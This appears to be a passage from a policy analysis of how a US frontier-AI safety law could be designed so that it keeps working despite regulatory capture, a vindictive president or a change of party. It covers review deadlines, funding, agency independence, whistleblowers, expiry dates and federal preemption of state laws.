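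A review deadline also needs a rule for whether a model is approved or refused when the agency misses it. Suppose an agency reviews 50 models a year and finishes 10 percent of the reviews a month late, and 2 percent of all models are too dangerous to release. Approval by default would let one dangerous model reach the public without a completed review every ten years on average. Refusal by default would delay five models a year by a month each, which at $400 million in lost sales per model would cost $20 billion over ten years. Refusal is the better default only if the one dangerous model would do more than $20 billion in damage. Refusal by default also gives officials a reason to delay a review when they want something from the developer.

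Mark and Scher think the greatest practical obstacle is that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could let the agency change its tests quickly while keeping the legal standard fixed, but critics and courts would then have less time to notice a bad change.

### Money, staff and whistleblowers

A regulator that depends on yearly budgets can lose its funding if it annoys Congress, and one that depends on fees may try to please the companies that pay them. A levy set by formula avoids both problems, as long as a company cannot escape it by changing regulators. However, independent funding does not stop a hostile director from declining the money. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting head declined to request the next payment.

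Fixed terms may do little to protect commissioners from removal by the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not bar the president from removing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director without cause. In 2025, the Court let Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. An AI safety bill should therefore still work if the president can dismiss everyone at the top of the agency.

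Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of employees with an industry background. Rules on the jobs staff take after they leave may matter too. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in "From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?" (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an engineer who could earn $800,000 a year more at an AI company would lose $1.6 million under a two-year ban on joining one. Many of the best candidates would never join the regulator, which would then depend even more on what companies told it.

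Whistleblowers can reveal problems that audits miss. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. A federal bill could also protect contractors and the regulator's own staff, who would be the first to know if a politician ordered them to fail a company. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so recipients should have to check them before acting.

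### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, but it also lets a small group end the law by blocking its renewal. A federal programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorism lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to passing the extension without a full debate. Companies facing an expiring AI safety law could try to make it lapse too, and might put off expensive safeguards in the meantime.

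Regular review carries less of this risk. SB 53 has no expiry date, but the state's technology department must recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Legislators can ignore the recommendations. A bill could also put an expiry date on the most dangerous powers, such as emergency shutdowns, and make the disclosure duties permanent.

### Safer forms of preemption

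A federal floor lets states set stricter rules if a federal agency is captured, but it also exposes companies to overly strict states. The Clean Air Act limits this risk for carmakers by allowing at most two standards for car emissions. California may set stricter rules than the federal government if it receives a federal waiver, and other states may copy California's rules but not write their own. This makes stricter state rules depend on federal consent, which can be withdrawn. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers.

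If Congress preempted only state laws on the development of frontier models, states could still regulate chatbots, hiring software and fraud, and the federal agency would be less valuable to capture than if Congress preempted all state AI laws. The boundary would still cause disputes, but Congress could reduce them by preempting only laws that a company cannot obey without retraining its model. Under that test, a state could require age checks for chatbots but could not dictate the training data.

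Congress could also delay preemption until federal duties take effect. If it passed a law in 2027 and the agency finished its rules in 2029, state laws would apply until 2029. Companies that wanted preemption would have a reason to help the agency finish, although they might settle for weak rules. A Cabinet secretary with the power to decide whether the rules were good enough could approve an empty standard to get rid of the state laws. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the minimum duties into the statute.

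State attorneys general could be allowed to enforce the federal rules, as they have long been able to enforce the federal law on children's online privacy. An administration could not then protect a developer just by declining to act. But developers would face more potential opponents, including attorneys general running for governor. Congress could require states to give the federal agency 60 days to act before they sue, and could let states object in court to an agency settlement they consider too lenient.

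### One bill under three kinds of pressure

The table tests whether each clause of an invented bill combining these ideas would still work as intended if the agency were captured, a president wanted to punish a developer, or a new administration disliked the law.

| Clause | Captured agency | Vindictive executive | Change of party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish frameworks and send incident reports to the agency and the states | Holds | Holds | Holds |
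| The agency assigns auditors at random and pays them from a levy | Weakened: it can license only lenient auditors | Weakened: it can threaten their licences | Weakened: it can refuse to spend the money |
| The agency may delay a release for 30 days on published grounds; longer delays need a judge | Fails: it never uses the power | Weakened: 30 days is still expensive | Weakened: it can stop using the power |
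| Commissioners have fixed terms | Fails: captured members stay | Fails if the president can remove them | Fails if the president can remove them |
| Whistleblowers may go to the agency, a state or Congress | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| States may enforce the federal duties | Holds | No protection | Holds |
| States may not add duties on frontier development while federal rules are in force | Fails: weak rules still block the states | No protection | Fails if rules stay in force but nobody applies them |
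| The ban on state duties ends after five years, but developers' duties continue | Holds, but late | No protection | Holds, but late |

If former lawyers for the two largest developers ran the agency, they could license lenient auditors and approve every model. A developer could sue over a refusal, but outsiders would struggle to challenge a lenient approval. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. States would still receive incident reports and could sue a developer that broke its federal duties, but for up to five years they could not impose stricter ones. Letting states exceed the federal requirements for audits and incident reports would solve that problem, though one state could then demand far too much.

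A vindictive president would find the 30-day delay more useful. Delaying three of a critic's models a year would cost the company $1.2 billion at $400 million a month, and no judge would have to approve the delays. Cutting the limit to ten days would reduce the cost to $400 million but leave less time for a real safety test. The agency should also have to publish its reasons for approvals, so that a developer could show that the agency had treated a rival with similar test results better. The president could still use procurement law or export controls against a critic. Congress could make the bill the only way to delay a release on safety grounds, but it would probably want an exception for national security, the justification the administration used in 2026.

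The statute could more easily survive a change of party, because repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. A new administration could rewrite the agency's rules, but it would have to justify the changes. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, finding the reasons given for it inadequate. Officials could avoid having to justify a change by leaving the rules in place and no longer assigning auditors. The bill would then still stop states from imposing their own duties on developers, even though nobody was checking those developers. To prevent this, the ban on state duties should lapse automatically if the agency has not published an audit of every large developer in the past year, which a court could easily verify.
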